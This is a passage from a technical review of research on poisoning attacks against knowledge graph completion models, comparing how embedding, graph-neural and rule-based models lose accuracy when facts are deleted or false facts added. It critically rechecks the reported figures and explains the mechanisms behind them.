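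Li and colleagues present readable reasons as an advantage over rules. In the "feverish" case, the language model's explanation correctly stated that the reverse link supports the target. But the model also rejected the fact that symptom is the hypernym of pyrexia because it interpreted the relation backwards, although it had just interpreted another hypernym fact correctly. It still chose the right fact to delete. The damage after deletion measures the quality of the choice, not of the reasons, and the language model has no access to the model whose behaviour it is explaining. A rule reads less fluently, but anyone with the graph can check its confidence by counting.

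## Seven models under edits meant to lower overall accuracy

The attacks so far each targeted a prediction chosen in advance, and researchers tested them mostly on embedding models. Zhao and colleagues instead made untargeted attacks, using only the training graph, and measured the damage to seven models: the embedding models TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, the graph-neural models R-GCN and CompGCN, and the rule-based models RNNLogic and NCRL.

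Without a target, the attacker needs another way to identify important facts. Zhao and colleagues used rules. They assumed that a fact matters if it supports one of the graph's regularities, and that false facts do the most harm if they create a regularity that isn't there.

### Deleting what strong rules conclude

The rules come from NCRL, trained on the clean graph. NCRL learns from random walks (Cheng, Ahmed and Sun, 2023, *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*). Its confidence in the birthplace rule is the probability it gives to nationality as the direct link between the two ends of a walk that follows bornIn and then locatedIn.

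Zhao and colleagues used rules with two conditions and kept the 50 most confident for each relation. A rule gives credit to every recorded fact that it correctly concludes:

$$f(x,\rho) = \begin{cases}\alpha(\rho) & \text{if the rule } \rho \text{ concludes the recorded fact } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here α(ρ) is the rule's confidence. The influence of a fact combines its credit from all the selected rules:

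$$F(x) = \mathrm{Pool}_{\rho}\, f(x,\rho)$$

Zhao and colleagues mention the mean and the maximum as ways to pool the credits but do not say which they used. The attacker deletes the facts with the highest influence until the budget runs out.

In the invented graph of five people, the birthplace rule has a counted confidence of 0.6 and the marriage rule 0.5. Both conclude that Anna is French, so taking the mean gives her nationality an influence of (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. Only the birthplace rule concludes Bruno's and Carla's nationalities, which get 0.3 each. Neither rule concludes Dario's, which gets 0. The attacker deletes Anna's nationality first.

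The birthplaces get no credit because they are conditions of the rule, not conclusions. Betz and colleagues deleted conditions to stop a rule from reaching one target. If conclusions are deleted instead, the birthplace rule can still apply to Emil, but it loses the cases that support it. If the attacker deletes the nationalities of Anna, Bruno and Carla, the rule's counted confidence falls from 3/5 to zero.

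### Adding what altered rules infer

For additions, the attacker starts from the ten least confident of the learned rules for each relation and makes them worse by replacing the relation in one condition. A random replacement often gives a rule that never applies. If hasJob replaces locatedIn in the birthplace rule, for example, something would have to be both a birthplace and a person with a job. Zhao and colleagues therefore pick the replacement that most often occurs with the same entities as the original relation:

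$$\mathrm{cor}(r\to r_i) = \frac{\text{number of entities that have both } r \text{ and } r_i}{\text{number of entities that have } r}$$

Suppose the attacker alters the second condition of the marriage rule, which is about the spouse's nationality. Six entities in the invented graph occur in nationality facts. Four of them also occur in bornIn facts, three in marriedTo facts and two in locatedIn facts, so bornIn has the highest correlation, at 0.67. The altered rule is

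$$\text{nationality}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{marriedTo}(X,A),\ \text{bornIn}(A,Y)$$

The attacker adds facts inferred by treating the city where a person's spouse was born as that person's nationality, such as (Anna, nationality, Turin) and (Emil, nationality, Turin).

The correlation doesn't distinguish heads from tails, so it can still produce a useless rule. If the attacker replaces marriedTo instead, bornIn again scores highest, but the new rule depends on the nationality of a city, so it infers nothing.

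The attacker samples the added facts from everything the altered rules infer, according to how often each relation occurs. Zhao and colleagues do not describe checking that the inferred facts are false, so some may happen to be true. Choosing replacement relations by correlation lowered accuracy more than choosing them at random. On WN18RR, it cut TransE's Hits@10 to 43.17%, compared with 48.40% for random replacement, and DistMult's to 47.65%, compared with 51.47%. On FB15k-237, the gap was 3.9 points for TransE but only 0.7 for DistMult. Rules with three conditions reduced accuracy less than rules with two.

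### The damage at a 10% budget

Zhao and colleagues compared their rule-based edits with random ones. Random deletions can remove any training fact, and random additions are recorded facts with the head or tail replaced by a random entity. The first table gives Hits@10 in per cent after deleting a tenth of the training graph. The drops are relative and are for the rule-based edits.

| Model | FB15k-237: clean | Random | Rules | Drop | WN18RR: clean | Random | Rules | Drop |
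|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 48.20 | 45.44 | 44.76 | 7% | 49.90 | 45.20 | 42.39 | 15% |
| DistMult | 40.40 | 38.53 | 37.45 | 7% | 52.94 | 48.28 | 44.94 | 15% |
| ComplEx | 43.04 | 41.01 | 40.15 | 7% | 55.82 | 51.16 | 47.42 | 15% |
| R-GCN | 42.68 | 40.38 | 39.65 | 7% | 42.49 | 38.88 | 35.53 | 16% |
| CompGCN | 53.30 | 49.42 | 49.22 | 8% | 53.80 | 48.42 | 44.31 | 18% |
| RNNLogic | 48.52 | 45.31 | 38.09 | 21% | 52.49 | 46.62 | 36.34 | 31% |
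| NCRL | 54.12 | 53.99 | 48.43 | 11% | 60.91 | 63.08 | 61.07 | 0% |

The first five models had nearly the same losses, 7% or 8% on FB15k-237 and 15% to 18% on WN18RR. Most of that loss comes from having a tenth less data. The chosen deletions lowered their Hits@10 by only 0.2 to 1.1 points more than random deletions did on FB15k-237, and by 2.8 to 4.1 points more on WN18RR.

RNNLogic is the exception, losing 7 points more from chosen deletions than from random ones on FB15k-237 and 10 points more on WN18RR. This is expected, because RNNLogic learns rules and the attack deletes facts that rules predict correctly. NCRL also learns rules, yet chosen deletions did not lower its score on WN18RR, and random deletions raised it.

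The second table gives the same figures for additions:

| Model | FB15k-237: clean | Random | Rules | Drop | WN18RR: clean | Random | Rules | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 48.20 | 44.30 | 42.25 | 12% | 49.90 | 47.13 | 43.17 | 13% |
| DistMult | 40.40 | 40.89 | 38.26 | 5% | 52.94 | 51.55 | 47.65 | 10% |
| ComplEx | 43.04 | 43.71 | 41.27 | 4% | 55.82 | 54.48 | 52.41 | 6% |
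| R-GCN | 42.68 | 39.79 | 40.34 | 5% | 42.49 | 41.80 | 42.69 | 0% |
| CompGCN | 53.30 | 52.62 | 53.03 | 1% | 53.80 | 51.61 | 52.86 | 2% |
| RNNLogic | 48.52 | 47.93 | 47.46 | 2% | 52.49 | 50.03 | 42.73 | 19% |
| NCRL | 54.12 | 49.85 | 49.16 | 9% | 60.91 | 53.00 | 43.65 | 28% |

False facts separate the models much more than missing ones do. TransE lost the most on FB15k-237, and the two rule-based models lost the most on WN18RR. (By MRR the order on WN18RR is different: DistMult lost 38% and NCRL 21%.)

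Zhao and colleagues conclude that most models withstand additions better than deletions. That holds for 12 of the 14 combinations of model and graph when measured by Hits@10 at this budget. The exceptions are TransE on FB15k-237 and NCRL on WN18RR.

The TransE exception depends on how the rules are learned. Zhao and colleagues repeated the attacks on three models with rules learned by RNNLogic instead of NCRL. Deletions chosen with RNNLogic's rules cut TransE's Hits@10 on FB15k-237 to 42.76%, a loss of 11%, close to the 12% it lost to additions. On WN18RR, the same change made the deletions much weaker, and TransE scored 46.90%, higher than after random deletions. A model's apparent robustness to deletion can therefore change by several points when the attacker learns the rules differently.

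### How far the graph-neural models resist false facts

The additions to WN18RR did not reduce R-GCN's accuracy, and CompGCN lost little accuracy on either graph. Zhao and colleagues suggest that graph neural models learn more robust representations.

On both graphs, false facts made from altered rules did less harm to R-GCN and CompGCN than random false facts did. On WN18RR, additions chosen by comparing TransE's gradients did slightly more harm, lowering R-GCN by 3% and CompGCN by 4%. Those losses are small, so the two models seem fairly resistant on that graph. But this is partly because the rule-based attack doesn't suit them, and an attack designed for graph-neural models might do more harm. Newer models that work differently may also be less resistant. *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) reports that edges added to the graph after training cut NBFNet's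 MRR from 0.274 to 0.088 on questions asking for the head of a hypernym fact.

R-GCN also had the lowest clean score on WN18RR. After the additions it scored 42.69%, below both RNNLogic (42.73%) and NCRL (43.65%), the two models that lost the most. Choosing R-GCN for its stability would therefore have brought no advantage over them under this attack. CompGCN would have been a better choice, with a score of 52.86%, and ComplEx was close behind at 52.41% despite losing 6%.

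### Larger budgets

Zhao and colleagues report that, across budgets of up to 25%, R-GCN was the most robust model against additions on both graphs, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the number of deletions grew. On WN18RR, a small share of false facts clearly lowered RNNLogic's accuracy, and further additions made little difference. TransE stayed more vulnerable to additions than to deletions on FB15k-237.

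The claim about R-GCN and additions does not fit the FB15k-237 results at a 10% budget, where four of the other six models lost a smaller share of their Hits@10 than R-GCN did. The claim may hold at larger budgets.

Zhao and colleagues infer from R-GCN's decline under deletion that graph-neural models depend heavily on a dense graph, which gives them more structure to learn from. At the 10% budget, R-GCN and CompGCN lost a little over twice as much accuracy on the sparse WN18RR as on FB15k-237, but so did TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, which aren't graph-neural models. The two graphs also differ in subject matter and number of relations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of density.

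### An average that hides two opposite results

To compare families, Zhao and colleagues divided each model's Hits@10 after the attack by its clean Hits@10 and averaged the results within each family. They conclude that rule-based models are generally the most robust to deletion on WN18RR. Here is the same calculation for the rule-based attacks at a 10% budget:

| Share of Hits@10 kept | TransE, DistMult, ComplEx | R-GCN, CompGCN | RNNLogic, NCRL |
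|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, FB15k-237 | 93% | 93% | 84% |
| Deletion, WN18RR | 84.9% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| Addition, FB15k-237 | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| Addition, WN18RR | 90% | 99% | 77% |

At this budget, the rule-based average on WN18RR is level with that of the embedding models. It combines 69% for RNNLogic, the least robust of the seven models, with 100% for NCRL, the most robust, so it describes neither of them. The rule-based average might be higher than the embedding average at other budgets, but two models would still be too few to show much about rule-based models in general.

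The text also understates RNNLogic's drop in MRR on WN18RR. It reports a drop of 20.97%, but the scores in the results table fall from 46.44 to 32.88, a drop of 29.2%.

Zhao and colleagues make conflicting claims about how well rule-based models withstand added false facts. In the introduction, they describe models that use graph neural networks or rules as resilient to these additions, but in the conclusion they describe rule-based models as sensitive to them. The results for WN18RR support the claim in the conclusion, and those for FB15k-237 are mixed.

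### Does NCRL suffer because the attack uses its own rules?

NCRL supplied the rules for the attack and was also one of its victims. Its 28% loss might therefore show only that a model is easy to attack with a copy of itself. The other attacks offer a check, because they chose their edits without NCRL. The table gives NCRL's Hits@10 after each:

| Edits chosen with | Additions, WN18RR | Additions, FB15k-237 | Deletions, WN18RR | Deletions, FB15k-237 |
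|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 60.91 | 54.12 | 60.91 | 54.12 |
| Random choice | 53.00 | 49.85 | 63.08 | 53.99 |
| TransE's vectors | 48.98 | 49.16 | 61.23 | 51.45 |
| TransE's gradients | 45.09 | 51.32 | 61.74 | 56.94 |
| RNNLogic's rules | 48.02 | 47.94 | 63.24 | 56.11 |
| NCRL's rules | 43.65 | 49.16 | 61.07 | 48.43 |

For additions, the suspicion is mostly wrong. On WN18RR, gradients from TransE did nearly as much damage to NCRL as its own rules did. Even random false facts lowered NCRL's accuracy by 13%, more than twice the drop for any other model. RNNLogic's rules did 4.4 points less damage to NCRL than its own rules did, but they also did 2.2 points less damage to TransE, so part of the gap arises because NCRL's rules make a stronger attack on this graph. On FB15k-237, RNNLogic's rules did more damage to NCRL than its own rules did.

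For deletions on FB15k-237, the suspicion looks justified. NCRL lost 11% when the attacker used NCRL's own rules, but its score rose when the attacker used RNNLogic's. RNNLogic's Hits@10 after deletion was similar whichever model supplied the rules, at about 37% or 38% on FB15k-237 and 36% or 37% on WN18RR.

### Clean scores that do not match

The second-to-last column is also strange, because all five sets of deletions on WN18RR raised NCRL's score, though by less than half a point in two cases. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between training runs, but Cheng and colleagues found that NCRL's Hits@10 had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on WN18RR and 0.4 on FB15k-237. If the model was as stable in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the 2.2-point rise after random deletions is unlikely to be due to chance.

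NCRL's clean scores are also hard to reconcile with those in other papers. Le, Son and colleagues (2025), in *SLogic*, reran the model because they noticed that its published scores depend on a generous treatment of ties.

| Test of NCRL | Rank of a tied correct answer | WN18RR: MRR | Hits@10 | FB15k-237: MRR | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | First among those tied | 0.66 | 85.0 | 0.29 | 46.8 |
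| Le and colleagues | Average position | 0.27 | 33.9 | 0.17 | 32.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not stated | 0.23 | 60.9 | 0.41 | 54.1 |

The scores for the other models raise fewer doubts. *RNNLogic* (2020), which introduced the model of that name, lists published scores for TransE, DistMult and ComplEx. Zhao and colleagues' clean Hits@10 scores for these three models are within two points of the published ones on FB15k-237 and within five on WN18RR. The paper also reports scores for two versions of RNNLogic, one that uses only rules and one that also uses entity vectors from an embedding model. Zhao and colleagues don't say which version they tested. Their WN18RR score of 52.5% is close to the rules-only version's 53.1%, but their FB15k-237 score of 48.5% is between the rules-only version's 44.5% and the other version's 53.0%.

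Ties are common in rule-based models because every candidate that no rule predicts gets the same score, usually zero. They can also distort results for other models. On FB15k-237, the neural model ConvKB gave an average of 125 wrong candidates the same score as the correct answer (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019, *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*). Placing the correct answer at random among them, instead of first, lowered ConvKB's MRR from a reported 0.396 to 0.243.

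For a rule-based model, the treatment of ties could produce the pattern that NCRL shows. For example, a WN18RR question might have six wrong candidates that rules predict and a correct answer that no rule predicts. The correct answer then scores zero, tied with about 41,000 other candidates. If it is ranked first among them, its rank is 7 and the question counts toward Hits@10. If false facts lead the rules to predict five more wrong candidates, the rank falls to 12 and the question no longer counts. If deletions leave the rules predicting only two wrong candidates, the rank improves to 3. The rank changes even though the model has no evidence for the correct answer in any of these cases.

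With this treatment of ties, additions should lower Hits@10 and deletions may raise it, even when the edits are random. NCRL's results on WN18RR follow that pattern throughout. Cheng and colleagues found that randomly removing facts from two small graphs, Kinship and UMLS, made little difference to NCRL, but the treatment of ties could have hidden a loss there too.

The handling of ties might even explain why RNNLogic and NCRL responded so differently to deletion. *RNNLogic* specifies that tied answers receive their average position, which would rank the correct answer in the example about 20,500th. If Zhao and colleagues ran each model with its own evaluation code, an answer that lost its last supporting rule would fall thousands of places in RNNLogic's ranking but could stay near the top of NCRL's.

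This remains a hypothesis, and NCRL's clean scores are evidence against its simplest version. If the rules predict nothing for a question, the correct answer would rank first and raise the MRR, and Cheng and colleagues report that 56% of correct answers ranked first on WN18RR. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the MRR was 0.23, so at most 23% ranked first. On FB15k-237, Zhao and colleagues' clean scores are higher than those Cheng and colleagues obtained with the generous treatment. Zhao and colleagues' version of NCRL must therefore differ in some other way too.

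RNNLogic lost 19% on WN18RR when false facts were added. This is better evidence than NCRL's 28% loss that false facts can mislead a rule-based model, because RNNLogic's score before the edits roughly matches its published score. To find out how much of NCRL's loss is real, someone would have to repeat the attack and give tied answers their average rank.

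## Why model families respond differently to false and missing facts

Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy of seven models after their edits, but examined internal changes in only two, comparing NCRL's rules and TransE's relation vectors before and after the edits. The responses of the other five can be explained only from their formulas or by conjecture.

The common expectation that embeddings tolerate errors better than logic is fair for hand-written rules that a program applies without exception. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Logics and Embeddings* that symbolic reasoning often cannot cope with noise, while embeddings can. But RNNLogic and NCRL learn their rules from the graph and give each one a weight, so a false fact can change the weights or trigger a sound rule where it shouldn't apply.

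### TransE and the average displacement

Suppose TransE's entity vectors are fixed and training only has to choose the vector **r** for one relation. If it minimises the squared error over the relation's *n* facts,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \mathbf{h}_i+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{t}_i\rVert^2$$

then setting the slope to zero gives

$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{t}_i-\mathbf{h}_i)$$

The best relation vector is the average displacement from head to tail. If an attacker adds *m* false facts with an average displacement of **d**, it becomes

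$$\mathbf{r}'=\mathbf{r}+\frac{m}{n+m}(\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{r})$$

With 10% false facts, the fraction is 1/11, so the relation vector moves 9% of the way towards **d**.

The damage depends on whether the false facts agree with each other. The altered marriage rule, for example, lists cities as people's nationalities. If the true nationality vector is (2, 1) and the displacement from a person to a city is (1, 0), the new nationality vector is (1.91, 0.91). This shifts the predicted position of every person's nationality by the same amount.

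Random false facts mostly cancel out. Half have a random tail, so their average displacement runs from the average head to the average entity. The other half have a random head, so theirs runs from the average entity to the average tail. Together they average **r**/2, so adding false facts equal to 10% of the original number should shorten the relation vector by about 4.5% without changing its direction. Random deletions should have even less effect. Deleting ten of a relation's 100 facts at random typically moves the average displacement by about 3% of the displacements' standard deviation.

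Zhao and colleagues' measurements partly fit this derivation. On FB15k-237, they compared the vectors of relations from four groups (films, people, music genres and locations). TransE gave relations in the same group similar vectors both before the edits and after deletions, but the similarity fell clearly after additions. The derivation predicts this drop if the altered rules pull each relation in a different direction.

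Zhao and colleagues say this explains why TransE is less robust to additions than to deletions on FB15k-237. The evidence is weaker than that claim suggests, because they didn't make the same comparison for a model that is robust to additions. Also, random false facts alone caused about two thirds of TransE's loss of Hits@10 from additions on this graph, although they should hardly turn the relation vectors on average.

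The rest of the damage may come through the entities. If the relation vectors are fixed instead, the best position for an entity is the average of the positions its facts imply, so adding one false fact to *k* true ones moves it 1/(*k* + 1) of the way to the false position. In FB15k-237, a relation has 1,148 training facts on average, while an entity appears in only about 37. An average entity in WN18RR appears in about four, so a single false fact would move it a fifth of the way. Random additions should therefore do more damage on WN18RR, but TransE loses 6% of its Hits@10 there and 8% on FB15k-237, so displaced entities can't be the whole explanation either.

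Squared error is also a simplification. TransE's usual loss uses plain distance, so a distant false fact pulls on the embeddings no harder than a near one, which makes outliers less harmful. The margin makes them more harmful, because a true fact stops pulling once it scores better than its corrupted version by the margin, while a false fact that doesn't fit keeps pulling. The 9% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the shift in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

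### DistMult and the coordinates a false fact strengthens

When DistMult trains on a fact, it changes each entry of the relation vector in proportion to the product of the head's and tail's entries at that position:

$$\Delta r_k \propto h_k\,t_k$$

Suppose the nationality vector is (1, 0.1, 1) and the false fact is (Anna, nationality, Turin), with Anna at (1, 2, 0) and Turin at (0, 2, 1). Multiplying Anna's and Turin's vectors entry by entry gives (0, 4, 0), so only the second entry of the nationality vector changes. A step of size 0.05 raises it from 0.1 to 0.3.

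Emil is at (1, 1, 0) and France is at (1, 0, 1). France scores 1 as Emil's nationality both before and after the step, while Turin's score rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Three false facts with the same products would raise Turin's score to 1.4, above France's. In TransE, a shift in the relation vector would usually change France's score too.

With the entity vectors fixed, training on a false fact (*h*, *r*, *t*) changes the score of another triple (*h′*, *r*, *t′*) in proportion to

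$$\sum_k h_k\,h'_k\,t_k\,t'_k$$

The false fact therefore helps a wrong answer most when the two triples have similar heads and similar tails. Random false facts pair unrelated entities, so their effects have mixed signs and largely cancel. A hundred effects of size 1 typically add up to about 10 if their signs are random, compared with 100 if their signs are the same.

The results on WN18RR fit this. Random additions barely changed DistMult's MRR (39.3% before, 39.6% after), while additions from altered rules cut it to 24.4%. The 2021 composition attack, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to their setting, cut it to 33.2%. Both patterned attacks reduced Hits@10 by a much smaller share than MRR. This may be because a false pattern lifts a few wrong answers above the correct one without much changing the correct one's score, but that is a conjecture, since Zhao and colleagues did not report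 how DistMult's vectors changed.

### Averages over neighbours in graph-neural models

R-GCN averages an entity's neighbours separately for each relation. If an actor has 19 recorded films, a false twentieth film gets 5% of the weight in the film average. A false second birthplace gets 50%, because there is only one true birthplace. If the graph records no awards for the actor, one false award makes up the whole award average. Averaging therefore protects an entity only where it already has several true facts with the same relation.

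Deletions affect the same averages. Deleting one film out of 20 makes little difference, but deleting the only birthplace removes the birthplace term altogether, whereas adding one false birthplace only halves the true one's message. In a model with two layers, the deletion also removes the information about the country that the city's vector carried.

Deletions can leave some entities with no neighbours. If an attacker deletes 10% of the facts at random, an entity with one fact has a 10% chance of losing it, while an entity with four has a one in 10,000 chance of losing them all. If the attacker deletes 25%, the chances rise to one in four and one in 256. This is consistent with the sharp decline in R-GCN's performance as deletions increased, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model's need for a dense graph.

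Dilution explains the results for additions less well. An average WN18RR entity has about four facts spread over several relations, so most of its averages cover only one or two neighbours. Dilution should be weak there and much stronger on FB15k-237, so false facts should cause larger losses on WN18RR. CompGCN fits this prediction, since random false facts reduced its Hits@10 by 4% on WN18RR and 1% on FB15k-237. R-GCN shows the opposite order, with losses of 2% on WN18RR and 7% on FB15k-237.

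DistMult is a useful comparison for R-GCN, which normally uses DistMult's scoring formula. Random additions to FB15k-237 slightly raised DistMult's Hits@10 but lowered R-GCN's, so combining information from neighbours seems to have hurt R-GCN there. With additions from altered rules on WN18RR, DistMult lost 10% and R-GCN lost nothing. R-GCN uses the same matrix for a relation across the whole graph, so training may fit that matrix to the many true messages and give less weight to false ones. This could explain the WN18RR result, but nobody has examined the matrices to check.

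### What edits do to support and confidence

*Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) defines a rule's support as the number of distinct pairs of entities for which the graph records both the rule's conditions and its conclusion. The rule's counted confidence is its support divided by the number of pairs that meet the conditions. A missing conclusion counts as a failure, so an attacker can turn a success into a failure by deleting a true conclusion.

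Suppose a sound rule is right in 45 of 50 cases, for a confidence of 0.90, and a bad rule is right in 40 of 100, for a confidence of 0.40. An attacker deletes 20 facts that the sound rule concludes, which lowers its confidence to 25 of 50, or 0.50. The attacker then adds 30 false facts that the bad rule concludes, which raises its confidence to 70 of 100, or 0.70. After these 50 edits, the bad rule outranks the sound one, even though the facts that meet each rule's conditions are unchanged.

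AMIE's definition of confidence ignores people with no recorded nationality, so deleting facts can have less effect. Suppose the sound rule's five failures are all people with another recorded nationality, and the 20 people whose nationality the attacker deletes have no other. Those 20 cases are then excluded, leaving 25 successes in 30 cases and a confidence of 0.83. The additions work as well as before if the people affected already have another recorded nationality, because each addition then turns a failure into a success.

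Rules with few cases are the easiest to fake. Raising a rule with *n* cases and support *s* to confidence *c* takes *cn* − *s* false facts. For a rule with no support, reaching a confidence of 0.8 takes four false facts if the rule has five cases, and 400 if it has 500. The five-case rule would rank as high as the 500-case rule but would rarely apply.

Eiter and colleagues found that a rule's confidence is a poor guide to its usefulness. When they kept only the 1% of AnyBURL's rules for WN18RR with the highest confidence by AMIE's definition, the MRR fell from 0.50 to 0.06, because those rules could predict the correct answer for only 6% of the test questions. Keeping the 1% with the most support left the MRR at 0.48. Selecting rules by support should therefore also remove many fake rules that take few edits to create, but Eiter and colleagues did not test this on a graph with adversarial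 edits.

They also found that the 64 rules with the most support were enough for an MRR of 0.42 on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, 5,338 rules gave only 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the full set. If other rule-based models also depend on a few high-support rules on WN18RR, an attack that damages those rules could harm many predictions. This might help explain why RNNLogic lost more accuracy on WN18RR than on FB15k-237, but Zhao and colleagues did not test AnyBURL, and RNNLogic learns different rules.

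A false fact could even count as evidence for itself. Consider the rule that a person has the same nationality as someone born in the same city. If both people could be Anna, a false nationality for Anna would support the prediction that she has that nationality. AnyBURL prevents this by requiring different variables to stand for different entities, although Meilicke and colleagues adopted that requirement to stop redundant rules from getting inflated confidences.

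### Deleting a condition instead of a conclusion

Deleting a condition removes the whole case from the count. If the attacker removes a condition from 20 of the sound rule's successful cases, the rule has 25 successes in 30 cases and a confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.50 after deleting 20 conclusions. Removing a condition from each of the rule's five failures would raise its confidence to 1.0. But the rule can no longer make a prediction in the cases that lost a condition, so this kind of deletion suits a targeted attack better than an untargeted one.

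Several of a rule's cases can depend on the same fact, so deleting that fact removes them all. In the invented graph of five people, deleting (Lyon, locatedIn, France) removes the cases of Anna, Bruno and Emil and leaves only Carla and Dario, so the birthplace rule's confidence falls from 3/5 to 1/2.

A fact can also be a conclusion of one rule and a condition of another, which can spoil an attack. The birthplace rule correctly concludes that Carla is Italian, so deleting her nationality lowers that rule's confidence to 2/5. But the marriage rule can't predict that Emil is Italian without Carla's nationality. After the deletion, France is the only answer either rule gives for Emil, so an edit meant to weaken the correct prediction has removed the competing one. Zhao and colleagues' deletion score doesn't account for a fact's role as a condition.

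### Why random edits seldom change which rules win

Random additions rarely support the same bad rule. Take one particular false triple on FB15k-237, and suppose that its head and tail occur, in those positions, in 100 recorded facts with the same relation. At a 10% budget, each of those facts gets a corrupted copy about one time in ten. Half of the copies replace the entity that would have to change, and the chance of picking the right replacement is one in 14,541. The expected number of times the triple appears is

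$$100\times 0.1\times 0.5\times\frac{1}{14{,}541}\approx 0.0003$$

The bad rule with 40 successes has 60 other conclusions that an attacker could add. The attacker would need to add 30 of them to raise the rule's confidence to 0.70, but random additions would include only about 0.02 of them on average. Zhao and colleagues' attack avoids this problem because each false fact it adds is a conclusion of some altered rule.

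Random additions lower the confidence of sound rules. If each relation has 10% more facts and the false ones connect to other facts as often as the true ones, a rule with two conditions applies in 1.1² = 1.21 times as many cases. Almost none of the new cases have a recorded conclusion, so a confidence of 0.90 falls to 0.74. A rule with one condition falls only to 0.82. These drops are upper limits, because many random facts won't connect to anything. Rules of the same length should keep roughly the same ranking. The larger risk may be that a false birthplace triggers a sound rule, which then predicts a wrong country with the same confidence as the right one.

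Random deletions have an even more uniform effect. When an attacker deletes 10% of the facts at random, both conditions of a two-condition rule survive in 81% of cases, and the conclusion also survives in 90% of those. If each case depends on a single path through the graph, the confidence of every rule falls by a tenth and their order doesn't change. The model performs worse mainly because two-condition rules can no longer make predictions in the other 19% of cases. Deleting only conclusions has the opposite effect, since the rules still apply but the ones the attacker targets have lower confidence.

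RNNLogic's results broadly fit these calculations. Random additions reduced its Hits@10 by only 1% on FB15k-237 and 5% on WN18RR, and deletions aimed at conclusions did much more damage than random ones. NCRL's results don't fit, since random additions reduced its Hits@10 by 13% on WN18RR.

### Using the strongest rule or combining several

A change in one rule's confidence affects the answer only if it changes the ranking of the candidates, and that depends on how the model combines its rules. AnyBURL compares candidates by their strongest rule and uses weaker rules only to break ties. The main alternative, called noisy-or, treats the rules as independent evidence:

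$$\text{score}=1-\prod_i(1-c_i)$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the confidence of the *i*th rule that predicts the candidate. In an example from *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023), three rules with confidences of 0.64, 0.44 and 0.41 predict that Anna works for Google. The prediction's score is 0.64 when only the strongest rule counts and 0.88 when noisy-or combines all three.

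Noisy-or can protect a correct answer that has several supporting rules. Suppose the sound rule and two weaker ones, with confidences of 0.4 and 0.3, predict the correct answer, while only the bad rule predicts the wrong one. The table gives the scores before and after the 50 edits, assuming that the two weaker rules don't change:

| Method | Correct, before | Wrong, before | Correct, after | Wrong, after |
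|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest rule | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Noisy-or | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Scoring by the strongest rule alone ranks the wrong answer first, while noisy-or still ranks the correct answer first. Noisy-or is weaker against other edits. If one false fact triggers five similar rules, each with confidence 0.3, noisy-or scores the wrong answer 0.83, even though all five rules rest on the same evidence. Scoring by the strongest rule gives it 0.3.

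Such overlap is a problem even without an attacker. *SAFRAN* (2021) reports that noisy-or did worse than the strongest-rule method because most rules learned from real graphs are partly redundant. Betz and colleagues found that, with AnyBURL's rules on WN18RR, noisy-or had an MRR of 0.446, while using the strongest rule and breaking ties with weaker ones had an MRR of 0.497. On FB15k-237, the two methods were nearly equal. Applying noisy-or to only the five strongest rules for each candidate raised the MRR to 0.499 on WN18RR and 0.347 on FB15k-237. That limit would also restrict how many redundant rules an attacker could exploit, but these comparisons all used clean graphs.

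Some relations have no strong rule to begin with. Meilicke and colleagues found that nearly all of AnyBURL's rules for predicting a person's employer had confidences below 0.4. AnyBURL's MRR for this relation was 0.34, while embedding models reached 0.38 to 0.43, apparently because they combined weak evidence better. An attacker would only need to raise a bad rule's confidence to about 0.4 for it to outrank nearly all the others.

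### The learned weights of RNNLogic

The calculations above use counted confidences, but neither of the rule-based models that Zhao and colleagues tested works that way. In the rules-only version of *RNNLogic*, a candidate's score is

$$\text{score}(e)=\sum_{\rho}\psi(\rho)\,N(\rho,e)$$

where ψ(ρ) is the learned weight of rule ρ and *N*(ρ, *e*) is the number of paths by which the rule leads from the entity in the question to candidate *e*. Training turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and adjusts the weights to make the recorded answers more probable. When RNNLogic selects rules, it favours those that add more to the correct answer's score than to the average candidate's.

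One version of RNNLogic scores an answer by adding the rule's weight for each path that reaches it, so false facts can change the top answer without changing any weight. If a rule with a weight of 0.5 reaches France by three paths and a rule with a weight of 0.4 reaches Turin by three, France scores 1.5 and Turin scores 1.2. A false fact that creates a fourth path to Turin raises its score to 1.6. Another version also weights each path by how well it fits a set of entity vectors, which might reduce the effect of false paths.

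Deleting a conclusion can penalize a rule on one training question but not another. RNNLogic trains on questions made from recorded facts, so deleting Anna's only nationality removes the question (Anna, nationality, ?), and the birthplace rule isn't penalized for answering France. But the question (?, nationality, France) remains if the graph still records Bruno as French. RNNLogic treats unrecorded facts as false during training, so Anna is now a wrong answer to that question, and the birthplace rule loses credit for predicting her. Deleting 20 conclusions should therefore lower the rule's weight, but the size of the drop can't be estimated from the fall from 0.90 to 0.50 under plain counting.

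### The learned confidences of NCRL

NCRL's confidence in a rule is the probability it assigns to the rule's conclusion being the direct link between the two ends of a path. These probabilities add up to 1 across all the relations and a "null" option, which means that no relation links the two ends.

The path sampling used by Cheng and colleagues gives failures much less weight than counting does. They limited how many paths without a direct link the model saw in training, and list a sampling ratio of 0.1 for every graph. If this means that the model sees one in ten of those paths, and if it fits the resulting proportions exactly, a rule with *n* cases and support *s* has a confidence of

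$$\alpha=\frac{s}{s+0.1\,(n-s)}$$

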